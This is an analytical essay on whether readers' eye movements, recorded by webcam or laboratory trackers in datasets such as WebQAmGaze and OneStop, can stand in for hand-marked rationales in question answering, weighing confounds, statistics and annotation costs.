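Even with good equipment, calibration accuracy ranged from 11% to 70% among people using the same laptop and lighting in the darkened room. The four people who wore glasses averaged 20% and the six who didn't averaged 54%, probably because lenses reflect light. A project that relied on webcams would therefore get worse data from people with glasses, or would have to leave many of them out.

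### Stopping at the answer

Brandl and colleagues suspected that early answers were easier to recover because people stopped reading when they found them. They didn't calculate how large this effect could be, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

Imagine a reader who spends the same time on every word and stops on reaching the answer, a fraction *p* of the way through the text. This reader has no preference for the answer at all. The answer words tie with everything before them, and a tie counts as one half. They beat everything after them, because the reader never looked at those words. A fraction *p* of the other words come before the answer and 1 − *p* come after it, so

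$$\text{ROC-AUC} = p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-p)\cdot 1 = 1-\frac{p}{2}$$

If answers are equally likely to appear anywhere in a text, *p* averages one half and the score averages 0.75. That is higher than the score for any of the three languages.

This also works if reading times vary at random from word to word, as long as the answer words are no more likely than the earlier ones to be read for a long time. An answer word will then have a longer reading time than an earlier word half the time, which gives the same result as a tie.

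The model also predicts that scores fall as the answer comes later:

| Position of the answer | Score from stopping early |
|---|---|
| First quarter of the text | 0.94 |
| Second quarter | 0.81 |
| Third quarter | 0.69 |
| Last quarter | 0.56 |

The English data showed the same trend. If people read the whole text and looked longer at the answer wherever it was, there would be no obvious reason for the score to depend on the answer's position.

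Real readers with no preference for the answer would score below 0.75, because some read on past it to make sure and webcam errors place some looks on lines that nobody has read. An actual score of 0.6 could therefore mean either that readers looked somewhat longer at the answer, or that they showed no preference for it and stopped early some of the time.

Word length is another possible cause. In the lighthouse passage, "Morley" is longer than most of the other words and "Ada" is shorter than most. Ranking all 27 words by number of letters, with no gaze data, gives a ROC-AUC of 0.58 for the answer. One invented passage proves nothing about XQuAD, but a gaze score of 0.6 needs to be compared with the score from word length on the same texts.

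Brandl and colleagues report no baseline for early stopping, word length or ordinary reading, though all three would be fairly easy to add. WebQAmGaze includes ordinary reading of XQuAD texts, so researchers could calculate the same score for people who didn't know the question. To control for early stopping, they could compare the answer only with the words before it. The reader in the simple model would then score exactly 0.5, and anyone who lingered on the answer would score higher.

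Shubi and Berzak's laboratory data give some reason to expect that a preference for the answer would survive this check. Their information seekers spent longer per word inside the critical span than before it, and their ordinary readers did not. Early stopping can't explain that, since readers reached the span only after going through the text before it. But those spans were much longer than XQuAD's answers, and the laboratory tracker was far more accurate than a webcam.

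### Easier ways to find the same words

If people do stop at the answer, gaze share is a poor way to use the recordings, because it discards where someone was looking just before pressing the space bar. That location should be a better clue than the total time spent on each word.

The answers that readers typed in WebQAmGaze are an even more direct clue. Among the participants Ribeiro and colleagues kept, 1,395 of 1,743 information-seeking trials (80%) ended with a correct answer. The researchers judged correctness mainly by how close the typed words were to the marked span. So in most trials, searching the text for what the reader typed would find the marked answer, or something close to it, without an eye tracker.

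Recovering the answer span is therefore a useful check on gaze but not a good reason to collect it. Gaze would be more valuable if it could recover the supporting words that people don't type, such as "kept its lamp". XQuAD's marked answers can't test that.

The paid workers received $7 for ten texts, plus bonuses, so averaging gaze over nine readers costs at least $6.30 per question. An annotator also has to read the text, but then only has to highlight a few words. Webcam gaze therefore doesn't look cheaper than highlighting unless a project needs many annotators per question or would be paying people to read the texts anyway.

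### Was this reader looking for something?

Using one reader per text would be much cheaper. A single laboratory recording is enough to tell fairly reliably whether the reader had a question in mind. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2025) trained programs to classify 19,438 recordings from OneStop, each of one person reading one paragraph. Half came from information seekers and half from ordinary readers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

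Reading speed alone gave 59.0% accuracy. The best single model, a neural network that received the text and the sequence of fixations, reached 90.3%, and a combination of 12 models reached 91.3%. Each participant had done only one kind of reading, so a model might have learned to recognize individuals instead of their goals. But the best single model was just as accurate for people who were not in its training data (90.9%).

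The model was right 77.6% of the time using only the first 5% of the fixations, about a second and a half of reading. Many readers could not have reached the relevant text by then, so the model must have relied largely on how they were reading rather than where the answer was.

That makes the method more useful for screening recordings than for finding rationales. Someone collecting gaze data could use it to discard recordings of readers who weren't really searching. It would probably work less well with webcams, which often aren't precise enough to show which word a person is looking at. Shubi and colleagues recommend models that ignore the text when calibration is poor, but the best of these reached only 67.3%, even with laboratory data.

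### What was this reader looking for?

Identifying the question is much harder. With three questions to choose from, Hadar and colleagues' simple methods based on gaze share barely beat the 33% expected by chance, and their best trained network reached 49.3%.

Two of the three questions share a critical span, so a program that always identified the right span, but used no other information, would be right every time on the question with its own span and half the time on the other two. Its overall accuracy would be 66.7%. The network's accuracy is about halfway between chance and that figure.

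The network scores 70.9% at identifying the correct span, which looks good beside the chance level of 55%. A program would get about 55% by picking one of the three questions at random and giving its span. Two of the questions share a span, and the true question and the guess both belong to that span in four of the nine equally likely combinations. Both are the remaining question in one more, so the guess is right in five out of nine.

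But a program could do better than that without any eye movements. Two thirds of the readers had one of the questions that share a span, so always choosing that span would be right 66.7% of the time, which makes 70.9% a modest result. The comparison is a little unfair because the network wasn't trained to exploit this imbalance. Its three-way score and its above-chance score on pairs of questions about the same span are better evidence that it learned something from gaze.

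The network also worked on new data, with a three-way accuracy of 49.9% for new readers, 49.0% for new texts and 47.8% when both were new.

### Noisy readers or a weak measure?

Hadar and colleagues attribute the failure of the simple methods to noise in one person's reading times. That is plausible, but the similarity measure could also be at fault. It compares each word with a summary of the question taken from the language model RoBERTa, without training on matching questions to the text that answers them. OneStop's questions make such matching difficult because they usually require an inference. On average, only about 29% of a question's content words appear in its critical span, and 15% appear in the rest of the paragraph. Even if someone looked only at the critical span, the measure might choose the wrong question.

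To test whether noise in the gaze explains the near-chance accuracy, researchers could replace the recorded gaze with that of an ideal reader who spends all their time on the critical span. If the measure still performed near chance, noise couldn't be the main problem. They could also average the gaze of the 20 people who were given each question. If accuracy rose sharply, that would support the noise explanation.

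Some existing results suggest that the gaze data itself may be limiting accuracy. Hadar and colleagues trained a version of the language model Llama 3.1 on different descriptions of the same recordings. It chose the right question 39.2% of the time when given a list of fixations in order, but only 33.9% when given totals for each word, including total fixation duration and the number of jumps to and from the word. The model didn't use the similarity measure, so the measure can't explain its poor performance on word totals. However, the researchers had trained it to write questions, not to choose between them, and it performed worse than their best network.

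When the researchers removed all the eye-movement measurements from their best network, leaving the sequence of fixated words and basic facts about each word, its accuracy fell only from 49.2% to 48.6%. The sequence still shows how often a reader returned to a word, so it retains part of what total fixation duration measures.

### Writing the question from scratch

Hadar and colleagues also asked language models to write the reader's question without a list to choose from. To score a generated question, they gave it to a question-answering model along with the paragraph and the four answer options for the *true* question. If the model picked the right option, they counted the attempt as a success.

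On new texts, Gemini 3 Pro's questions succeeded 68.3% of the time when it had the reader's eye movements and ten examples of other recordings with their questions. Without eye movements, its questions succeeded 63.6% of the time, so gaze added about five percentage points. Human-written questions about the same critical span succeeded 67.7% of the time, about as often as Gemini's with gaze. Questions about a different span succeeded 49.0% of the time.

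The high score without eye movements shows that this test is lenient, since the answer options and the paragraph are often enough to identify the right choice. Gemini scored much higher, at 80.4%, when the ten examples came from other people reading the same paragraph. But each paragraph has only three questions, so the reader's actual question would usually have been among the examples, which made the task closer to choosing a question than writing one.

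One paragraph describes the beaches, nightlife and cultural sites of the Greek island of Lemnos, and then its taxes. Some readers were given the question "What is among the primary attractions of Lemnos?" From one of their gaze recordings, Gemini produced "What does Lemnos have dozens of?", which is at least about the right part of the text. From another, it produced a question about why Lemnos would have to pay the first round of tax increases.

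## Does looking at a passage show that the reader used it?

Looking at a passage is only weak evidence that the reader used it. In laboratory recordings, people who answer correctly tend to concentrate on the relevant text. But more than half of the people who answer wrongly pick an answer that reflects a misreading of the relevant text, and people look at words for many reasons unrelated to the question.

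### The eye-mind assumption

The idea that gaze reveals thought owes much to a theory of reading that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, summarize its two main assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are looking at. The immediacy assumption is that they finish all the processing they can do on a word before they look away. If both were true, the time spent looking at a word would measure the mental work done on it, but wouldn't show what that work was.

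As evidence, Just and Carpenter tracked the eyes of 14 people reading texts of about 150 words and averaged the time spent looking at each word. Properties such as a word's number of syllables, its rarity and whether it ended a sentence accounted for 72% of the variation in these averages. They estimated that each extra syllable added 52 milliseconds.

Kliegl and colleagues objected that much of this could come from the limits of eyesight. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, so if their eyes happen to land near one end of a long word, they often need a second fixation near the other end, which about doubles the time spent on the word.

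Kliegl had also built a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, using realistic distances between them. The simulation involved no comprehension, but long words still received more viewing time because they take up more space. The correlation between word length and viewing time was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and 0.77 when he averaged eight.

Researchers usually average gaze rationales over readers to reduce noise, but averaging also strengthens patterns that have nothing to do with thought. Kliegl and colleagues therefore recommend comparing averaged reading times with those of a simulated random reader, rather than testing whether an effect differs from zero. The same comparison would suit gaze rationales.

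### Thinking about something else

People can also look at one thing while thinking about another. Anderson, Bothell and Douglass (2004), in *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes*, taught participants facts that linked a person to a location, such as "the baker is in the museum". Some of these people and locations appeared in more facts than others, which makes each of those facts slower to recall.

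In a later recognition test, participants looked more often and for longer at the facts that were harder to recall. This fits the eye-mind assumption that people think about whatever they are looking at. But having learned many facts about the baker lengthened looks at the location just as much as looks at "baker", whereas the assumption predicts that it should mainly lengthen looks at "baker". The order in which people looked at the two words didn't matter either. The researchers could explain the looking times with a model in which recall runs independently of eye movements. In this model, people look at harder facts for longer only because recall takes longer, regardless of where they are looking.

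Someone answering a question about a passage also has to recall the question and the earlier sentences. A reader might look at "1946" while still working out that "its lamp" means the lamp of the new lighthouse, and that time would be counted as time spent on "1946". The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in reading, though, because recognizing a memorized fact is much simpler than reading a passage.

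Readers also take in words they never fixate. Kliegl and colleagues point out that people skip "the" more often than three-letter verbs, which suggests that they can tell something about a word before deciding whether to fixate it. A gaze share of zero therefore doesn't mean that the reader ignored the word. In the lighthouse passage, a reader could easily skip "its" and still rely on the word.

Sometimes people look at a text without thinking about it. In *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) tracked the eyes of four students as they read all of *Sense and Sensibility*, over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions each. The students pressed a key whenever they noticed they were thinking about something else, and every two to four minutes they were prompted to say whether their mind had wandered. On average, they answered yes to about 9% of the prompts.

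Reichle and colleagues found that students' fixations were longer in the minute or two before they reported mind wandering than during normal reading. They also concluded that word properties affected reading times less when the mind wandered. This second finding looks shaky because it rests partly on effects reaching statistical significance more often in normal reading, for which the researchers had seven to ten times as much data. In the last minute before a report of mind wandering, the estimated effect of word length on total fixation duration was larger than in normal reading.

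Later studies found different signs of mindless reading. *Do your eyes give you away?* (Steindorf and Rummel, 2019) reviewed five studies, of which one reported fewer fixations during mindless reading and another reported more. In the paper's own, larger experiment, people read two chapters of a book by Oliver Sacks and answered ten prompts about their thoughts. Only longer reading time, more fixations and longer first fixations predicted mind wandering. A word's rarity also had less effect on reading times when people's minds had wandered, which supports Reichle and colleagues' second conclusion better than their own data did.

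Absent-minded reading also produces long looks, which is a problem for gaze rationales because they treat a high gaze share as a sign that a word mattered. The problem is probably smaller in question answering than in novel reading, since someone looking for an answer in a 100-word text has less time for their mind to wander. Paid online workers who want to finish quickly may lose focus more than volunteers.

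### Other reasons for a long look

Many ordinary features of a text lengthen looks whether or not the words help answer the question. The lighthouse passage has examples of several.

| Cause | Where it might arise |
|---|---|
| Length | "Lighthouse" needs more time than "lamp" |
| Rarity | "Granite" needs more time than "town" |
| Surprise | Few readers would predict "granite" after "a new one of" |
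| Spillover from the previous word | "Ada" gets some of the time that "granite" requires |
| Confusion | "Its" sends the reader back to see which lighthouse it means |

A word's position in its line also matters. Just and Carpenter's analysis accounted for whether a word began a line, and Kliegl and colleagues' accounted for both the beginnings and ends of lines.

Researchers measure surprise with surprisal, which they calculate from the probability that a language model gives to a word after seeing the words before it:

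$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, each additional bit adds the same amount of processing time.

Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, tested whether this still holds when people are looking for an answer. They used recordings of all 360 OneStop readers and controlled for the length and rarity of each word and the word before it. Reading times rose roughly linearly with surprisal in both information-seeking and ordinary reading. For information seekers, this held inside and outside the critical span.

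Even readers with a question in mind look longer at unexpected words, so they will spend more time on a surprising word than on a predictable one that matters more to the answer. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting the reading time predicted by a word's length, rarity and surprisal, and treating the remainder as a sign of relevance. But answers are often surprising because they are informative, so the correction could also remove some of the time that reflects relevance.

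The question should also change which words a reader expects. Someone who wants to know who kept the lamp expects a name. To capture this, Gruteke Klein and colleagues put the question in front of the paragraph and recalculated surprisal. The new values predicted information seekers' reading times no better than the old ones. They found the same result across 30 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all released by 2024.

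One reason may be that their main analysis used first-pass time, and knowing the question mostly affects rereading. Another, Gruteke Klein and colleagues suggest, is that reading time might depend on more than difficulty, since people may skim a sentence because it is irrelevant to their goal, not because it is easy. A short look, like a long one, can therefore have more than one cause.

Confusion is perhaps the most troublesome cause of eye movements for gaze rationales, because it mainly produces rereading, which is also the main sign that a reader has found relevant text. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated reader that chooses its eye movements to understand as much as possible with the least time and effort. After a first pass through a text, it goes back to the sentences it has understood worst. Bai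 and colleagues report that it reproduces many known patterns in human reading, including more skipping and less rereading under time pressure.

If people reread sentences because they found them hard, they will spend more total time looking at those sentences. When the sentence containing the answer is clear, a reader may get what they need in one pass and spend more time on a confusing sentence nearby.

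### Do people who look at the answer get it right?

If looking at the answer shows that people used it, those who look at it more should answer correctly more often. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in WebQAmGaze, but their results don't support their abstract's claim that "higher fixation duration on relevant text spans accurately indicates correctness".

For each kind of reading, they used seven measures to compare trials that ended in a right answer with trials that ended in a wrong one. The table gives the *p*-value for each comparison, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if right and wrong trials did not really differ.

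| Measure | Ordinary reading | Information-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations on the answer | 0.775 | 0.027 |
| Number of fixations in total | 0.191 | below 0.001 |
| Answer's share of the fixations | 0.069 | 0.677 |
| Time on the text | 0.384 | below 0.001 |
| Time on the answer | 0.636 | 0.045 |
| Answer's share of the time | 0.053 | 0.931 |
| Length of the trial | 0.028 | below 0.001 |

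Among information seekers, correct and incorrect trials differed in how long readers looked at the answer and how many times they fixated on it. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't say which trials had more looking time or more fixations. Their appendix, which repeats the tests for each language, also gives only *p*-values.

It is fairly easy to infer, though, that people spent more time on the answer in wrong trials. Those trials lasted longer, at 28.9 seconds against 23.2 for right ones, and the answer's share of the time was almost the same in both groups, given the noise in the data. If that share was 5%, the average share of fixations on the answer area across the whole dataset, people spent about 1.4 seconds on the answer in wrong trials and 1.2 seconds in right ones.

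The information seekers who answered wrongly probably looked at the answer for longer than those who answered correctly, which is the opposite of what the abstract claims. This may be because people search for longer when a question is hard, so they look more at everything, including the answer, and are also more likely to get the question wrong.

The differences in looking at the answer are also statistically weak. With seven tests, one *p*-value may well fall below 0.05 by chance, so Ribeiro and colleagues also apply a stricter threshold of 0.007 (0.05 divided by 7). Total fixations, time on the text and trial length meet it, but neither measure of looking at the answer does. The tests also treat all 1,765 trials as independent, although they came from 353 people who each did five, which can make the *p*-values too small.

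Oddly, the strongest link between the answer's share of gaze and correctness comes from people who didn't know the question as they read. In ordinary reading in Turkish, right and wrong trials differed in the share of fixations on the answer (*p* = 0.001) and the share of time (*p* = 0.002). Perhaps people remembered a detail better if they had happened to dwell on it, but it is again unknown whether the shares were higher in right or wrong trials. No other language had a significant difference on either measure. The researchers ran 56 tests, covering four languages, two kinds of reading and seven measures, so a result this strong is not very surprising.

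### Predicting a right answer

Researchers have long tried to predict comprehension from eye movements. In *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990), fixation durations helped distinguish university students who did well on reading tests from those who did less well. Such measures give some indication of how skilled a reader is, but they don't show whether the reader used a particular sentence to answer a particular question.

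Ribeiro and colleagues tried something closer to this by training programs to predict from eight gaze measures whether a trial would end in a right answer. Six of the measures come from the table above (all but trial length), and the other two are the average time per word inside and outside the answer. For information-seeking reading, the best program was right 69% of the time, compared with about 51% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also received the text's word count and average word length.

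Random guessing is too easy to beat here because 80% of these trials ended in a right answer, so a program that always predicted "right" would beat it without using gaze. Ribeiro and colleagues report weighted F1 scores, which combine the share of each kind of trial that a program finds with how often its predictions of that kind are correct. The gaze program scored 0.68, or 0.74 with the two text measures, while always predicting "right" would score about 0.71.

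Accuracy is a slightly unfair measure of the gaze programs because the researchers balanced the training data so that the programs would also learn to detect wrong answers, which a program that always predicts "right" never does. ROC-AUC would have been a better measure because its chance level doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

The gaze measures did worse when the researchers included people who had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Using gaze alone, the program that scored best in the main test was then right only 56% of the time, and another type of program reached 60%.

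The improvement from the two text measures may have little to do with reading. Ribeiro and colleagues split the trials at random, so the same texts appeared in training and testing. A text's word count and average word length together nearly identify it, so a program could learn which texts had hard questions. Testing on new texts and new readers would rule this out.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that information-seeking gaze provides reasonable proxies for human rationales. But a program that accurately predicted right answers might rely on the total number of fixations, which isn't specific to the marked answer. To test whether looking at the answer matters, researchers could remove the measures that concern it and check whether the predictions get worse.

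### The right place and the wrong answer

OneStop gives a much better view of what happens when people answer wrongly, because its wrong options are wrong in different ways. Each question has four:

- A is correct, and the critical span supports it.
- B is a misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C comes from a different part of the paragraph.
- D has no support in the paragraph.

Shubi and Berzak compared reading times according to the option that each person chose.

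| Option chosen | Ordinary reading | Information-seeking reading | Did information seekers spend longer per word inside the critical span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.9% | 86.9% | Yes |
| B | 10.1% | 7.6% | Yes |
| C | 5.4% | 4.0% | No significant difference (*p* = 0.18) |
| D | 2.6% | 1.5% | Barely significant (*p* = 0.049) |

Information seekers who chose C or D concentrated less on the critical span than those who chose A or B. Those who chose C spent the most time outside the span, which makes sense because their answer came from there. Shubi and Berzak found no sign that the difference between how ordinary readers read the span and the rest of the text depended on which option those readers chose.

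This is good evidence that gaze reflects where a reader's answer came from. Only 295 information-seeking trials ended in C and 114 in D, so the lack of a difference in either group could be due to the small number of trials. But the direct comparison with A and B was also significant, which makes that explanation less likely.

People who chose B looked longer at the critical span, just as people who answered correctly did, but still misunderstood it. This is a problem for using gaze as a rationale, because B accounted for 556 of the 965 wrong answers (58%) that information seekers gave. Gaze can help identify readers who took their answer from the wrong part of the text, but most mistakes were not of that kind.

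In one sense, the people who chose B did use the critical span. They based their answer on it, so it would be a fair rationale for that answer. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the research. Researchers studying how people reach their answers would want to keep these recordings, but those who want the evidence that justifies the *correct* answer would want to discard them. These recordings are easy to identify when each reader's answer is on record, but hard to identify from gaze alone.

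Shubi and Berzak's results may be compatible with those from WebQAmGaze, where readers spent about the same share of their gaze on the answer in right and wrong trials. WebQAmGaze's shorter marked spans and less accurate recordings could partly explain the different results. It also combines all wrong answers, so including people who found the right words but misread them could hide any difference due to people who never found them.

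### Four reasons to look

Suppose the question about the lighthouse passage is "When did the town build the new lighthouse?" The answer, 1913, isn't in the text. The reader has to combine "burned down in 1911" with "Two years later", and might look at parts of the passage for at least four reasons:

- **Finding:** The reader skims until they reach "the town built a new one" and stops there.
- **Understanding:** They go back to "1911" and add two years.
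- **Checking:** Having worked out 1913, they look at "Two" again to make sure.
- **Rejecting:** They look at "1946", the only other date, and see that it is about Ada Morley.

All four add to total fixation duration, but a rationale for the answer "1913" should include "1911" and "Two years later" but not "1946". If the reader hesitates over "1946", that date could easily get the highest gaze share of the three.

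The order of fixations might help to separate understanding from checking. A return to "1911" straight after "Two years later" looks like understanding, while a quick return just before the reader finishes looks more like checking. But Bai and colleagues' simulated reader also goes back to sentences it has not understood, so a late return could equally be a sign of difficulty understanding the text.

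Rejection is hard to detect in OneStop because readers see the four options only after the paragraph has gone. While reading, they can reject only the answers that occur to them. Researchers could still look for this by measuring how long people who chose A spent on the part of the paragraph that supports C. If they lingered there, they may have considered that text and rejected it.

### Changing the text

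Gaze recordings alone cannot show which text a reader used to answer a question. A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the reader's answer changes, similar to the erasure tests for model explanations.

For example, researchers could give half the readers the original passage and the other half a version that says "Four years later". A reader of the second version who answers "1915" must have used the word "Four", whether or not the tracker recorded a fixation on it. Changing "1946" to "1950" should not change the answer, even if everyone looks at that date. By doing this for many phrases, researchers could measure how well gaze share predicts which phrases people's answers depend on.

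Hiding words would help to separate the four reasons for looking. The words could be missing from the start, or an eye tracker could trigger the display to cover them as soon as the reader first looks away. The likely effects on accuracy are different:

| Reason for looking | Words missing from the start | Words covered after the first look |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, without understanding | Little change, since the answer was already wrong | Little change |
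| Understanding | Many more wrong answers | More wrong answers if understanding takes rereading |
| Checking | More wrong answers, since the words also supplied the answer | Little change |
| Rejecting | Little change, or fewer wrong answers | Little change |

Each group would need different people, because someone who has already read a passage may remember it. The texts would also have to state each important fact only once. If a passage gave the date of the new lighthouse twice, hiding one mention would make little difference to the answers, even if the reader had used that mention.

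Zou and colleagues applied a simpler test to annotators' key words, and it could also be used with eye movements. Researchers would show a new reader only the words that earlier readers looked at most and see whether that person can answer the question. This would show whether those words contain enough information to justify an answer, but not whether the earlier readers relied on them.

In OneStop, participants read two articles a second time with new questions. Some of them presumably answered from memory, hardly looking at the critical span. Counting these cases would give a rough idea of how often gaze fails to show which information readers used when they already know the text.

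## What do hand-marked spans capture that gaze does not, and the reverse?

A hand-marked span shows which words a person thinks justify an answer, even if they barely looked at some of them. Gaze shows how people searched for the answer, including where they hesitated and what they checked and rejected. For short texts, hand marking is cheaper and easier to verify, but the marks depend heavily on who makes them and what instructions they get.

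### What annotators mark

In SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, annotators marked only the answer. Most WebQAmGaze texts come from XQuAD, which consists of translations of part of SQuAD. Brandl and colleagues write that crowd workers supplied the answers and a majority vote decided between them. The marked answers in WebQAmGaze average fewer than three words.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked supporting evidence. One of them, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, so no stretch of the text could be the answer. Another, MultiRC, has questions that require information from several sentences. The marked evidence makes up about 7% of the text in BoolQ and 17% in MultiRC.

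DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient evidence, which is enough to support the answer, from comprehensive evidence, which is everything that supports it. In one set of movie reviews, the original marks covered about 7% of the text, but when new annotators marked all the evidence in a sample of the reviews, their marks covered 19%. If a passage gives a fact twice and an annotator marks only the first mention, a reader who finds the second will seem to be looking in the wrong place.

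In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) report that one annotator wrote OneStop's questions and marked the spans, and a second reviewed them. They marked a critical span for the correct answer and a distractor span, the text elsewhere in the paragraph that one wrong option is based on. In the dataset as first published, critical spans averaged 38 words and distractor spans 16.

One question asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The correct option is that it regulates international drug policy. A wrong option says that it was for discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, and the paragraph mentions that Bolivia thought the convention conflicted with its constitution. A careful reader might look for a long time at both this part and the part that supports the correct answer. Marked spans can show which part supports the answer, but total fixation duration can't.

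### The answer, the evidence and the search

The question about the lighthouse, "Who kept the lamp in the new lighthouse?", involves three different sets of words:

| Set | Words |
|---|---|
| The answer | "Ada Morley" |
| The evidence | "the town built a new one" and "Ada Morley kept its lamp" |
| Words useful in the search | "Skerry Point", "Ada Morley", "lamp" |

Someone looking for a person's name might check the capitalized words and stop at "Skerry Point" long enough to see that it is a place. This is a sensible way to search, but no annotator would mark "Skerry Point" as evidence.

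Gaze can therefore match the evidence perfectly and still score badly against the answer. Suppose a reader looks only at the 11 words of evidence, and looks slightly longer at each of the nine supporting words than at the two answer words, "Ada" and "Morley". This reader's gaze has a ROC-AUC of 1 against the evidence but 0.64 against the answer, because the reader looks at each answer word for longer than 16 of the other 25 words and for less time than the remaining nine.

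This explains only some of gaze's low scores on WebQAmGaze. In a 97-word text, the same nine supporting words would reduce the score only to 0.91. For the score to fall to the English average of about 0.6, about 38 words have to rank above a typical answer word, and few simple factual questions need that much evidence. Webcam errors and words that people read while searching could account for some of the rest.

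### How researchers have checked marked spans

One way to check marked spans is to see whether different people mark the same words. Simple percentages are misleading here because most words are unmarked, so people agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of words on which two annotators agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word text, and 15 of those words are the same. They agree on 90 words but would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.69.

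DeYoung and colleagues report kappas of 0.62 for BoolQ and 0.73 for MultiRC, which they describe as substantial agreement. But for BoolQ, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which inflates the agreement. The MultiRC figure is a fairer measure because they marked 99 documents themselves and compared their marks with the existing ones.

Another check is to remove the marked words and see whether a reader or model can still answer the question. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy did this for OneStop with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which they trained separately for each kind of input. They tested people only with the whole paragraph or with no paragraph. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

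| Text provided | RoBERTa | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 86.0% | 80.7% |
| Critical span only | 87.3% | Not tested |
| Paragraph without the critical span | 41.1% | Not tested |
| No paragraph | 37.2% | About 32% |

RoBERTa did as well with only the critical span as with the whole paragraph, and without it, the rest of the paragraph hardly helped. This is strong evidence that the spans contain what a reader needs to answer the question.

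However, these tests can't detect a span that is too long. If an annotator marked the whole paragraph, that span would pass both tests. To find out which words in a span matter, researchers would need to delete one phrase at a time and see whether accuracy falls. They should also test people, as Zou and colleagues did when they had people answer exam questions from a few key words.

### How instructions and annotators change the marks

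Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the marks depend on the workers and their instructions. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the correct answers for 100 common-sense questions and 100 short movie reviews, and asked them to mark the words that supported each answer.

Clients on the site approve or reject completed work, and Chiang and Lee found that workers with higher approval rates left far fewer responses to the common-sense questions unmarked. When they admitted anyone with a rate above 80%, about 17% of these responses had no marks, even though the instructions said that such responses would be rejected. The figure was about 1.7% for workers with rates above 95%. Some workers at every level marked only the first word or seemed to mark words at random.

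Chiang and Lee then varied the instructions, using only workers they had vetted. Workers marked more text after seeing examples that highlighted long phrases than after seeing ones that highlighted single words. They marked the least when asked for words whose removal would make them less confident in the answer. Showing examples did not make workers agree more.

Brandl and colleagues add that annotators' demographic backgrounds can bias rationales. But gaze also depends on the participants and their incentives. In WebQAmGaze, paid workers spent less time than volunteers on one of the longer texts, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the incentive to finish quickly.

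Even careful annotators can disagree. Zaidan and colleagues had four people highlight the reasons movie reviews were positive or negative. The least thorough highlighted about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase as a reason to call a review positive, and another highlighted part of the same phrase as a reason to call it negative. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

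People also often disagree about what counts as hate speech or offensive language. In *HateXplain* (2020), annotators highlighted about 5.5 words per hateful or offensive post, on average, to justify its label. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Disagreeing Rationales* that agreement on these words was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.62 in a Brazilian dataset marked by two experts. Agreement is probably higher for questions like who kept the lamp, which leave less room for opinion.

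Chiang and Lee's workers received the correct answer before they marked anything, so their marks show how people justify an answer they were given but are weak evidence of how people reach one. Gaze recorded while someone is still looking for the answer is better suited to studying how people find it.

### Graded values

Gaze gives every word a graded value, but researchers can also get graded values by averaging several people's marks. If two of three annotators mark the word "kept", its value is 0.67. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping these values, because a majority vote would turn 0.67 into 1 and hide the disagreement.

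Averaged marks measure how many annotators thought a word worth marking, while gaze shares measure how long readers looked at it. An averaged mark of 0.67 means that one annotator in three didn't think the word worth marking. A gaze share twice as high as another word's means only that readers spent twice as long on it. A word that every annotator considers slightly useful could therefore get the maximum averaged mark but almost no gaze time.

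### Cost

Marking adds less time when people have to read the text anyway. Zaidan and colleagues timed annotators judging reviews with and without highlighting their reasons. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three annotators and multiplied it by about 4.5 for the fourth. The researchers considered this close to a worst case, since each review needed many highlights to support a single yes-or-no judgment. They also suggested that eye tracking might collect rationales without this extra work.

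Marking all the evidence in a long document is slow. DeYoung and colleagues report averages of 5 minutes for a movie review, 21 minutes for a BoolQ article and 31 minutes for a clinical trial report. Annotating the trial reports required medical professionals and cost about $13 per report.

Gaze could in principle save the most time on long documents like these, but they are also the hardest to use with webcam eye tracking. Ribeiro and colleagues limited WebQAmGaze's XQuAD texts to 650 characters to fit small screens and keep sessions from running too long. They also recalibrated the tracker after every second text. A long article would need scrolling or many separate screens, and the reader would have more time to move their head.

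For short texts, hand marking looks cheaper. Nine webcam readers cost at least $6.30 per question, before bonuses of up to $2 a session and the cost of discarded recordings. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't pay workers who answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and they kept only 353 of the roughly 423 people who met that threshold. If paid workers were dropped at the same rate, each usable session would require paying for about 1.2 sessions, and nine usable readers would cost about $7.50 to $9.70 per question, depending on bonuses.

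The sessions lasted 18 minutes on average, so the $7 base payment came to about $23 an hour. At that rate, three annotators who each took a minute to read and mark a paragraph would cost about $1.20 in total. The one-minute figure is a guess, but marking would still be cheaper if it took five times as long.

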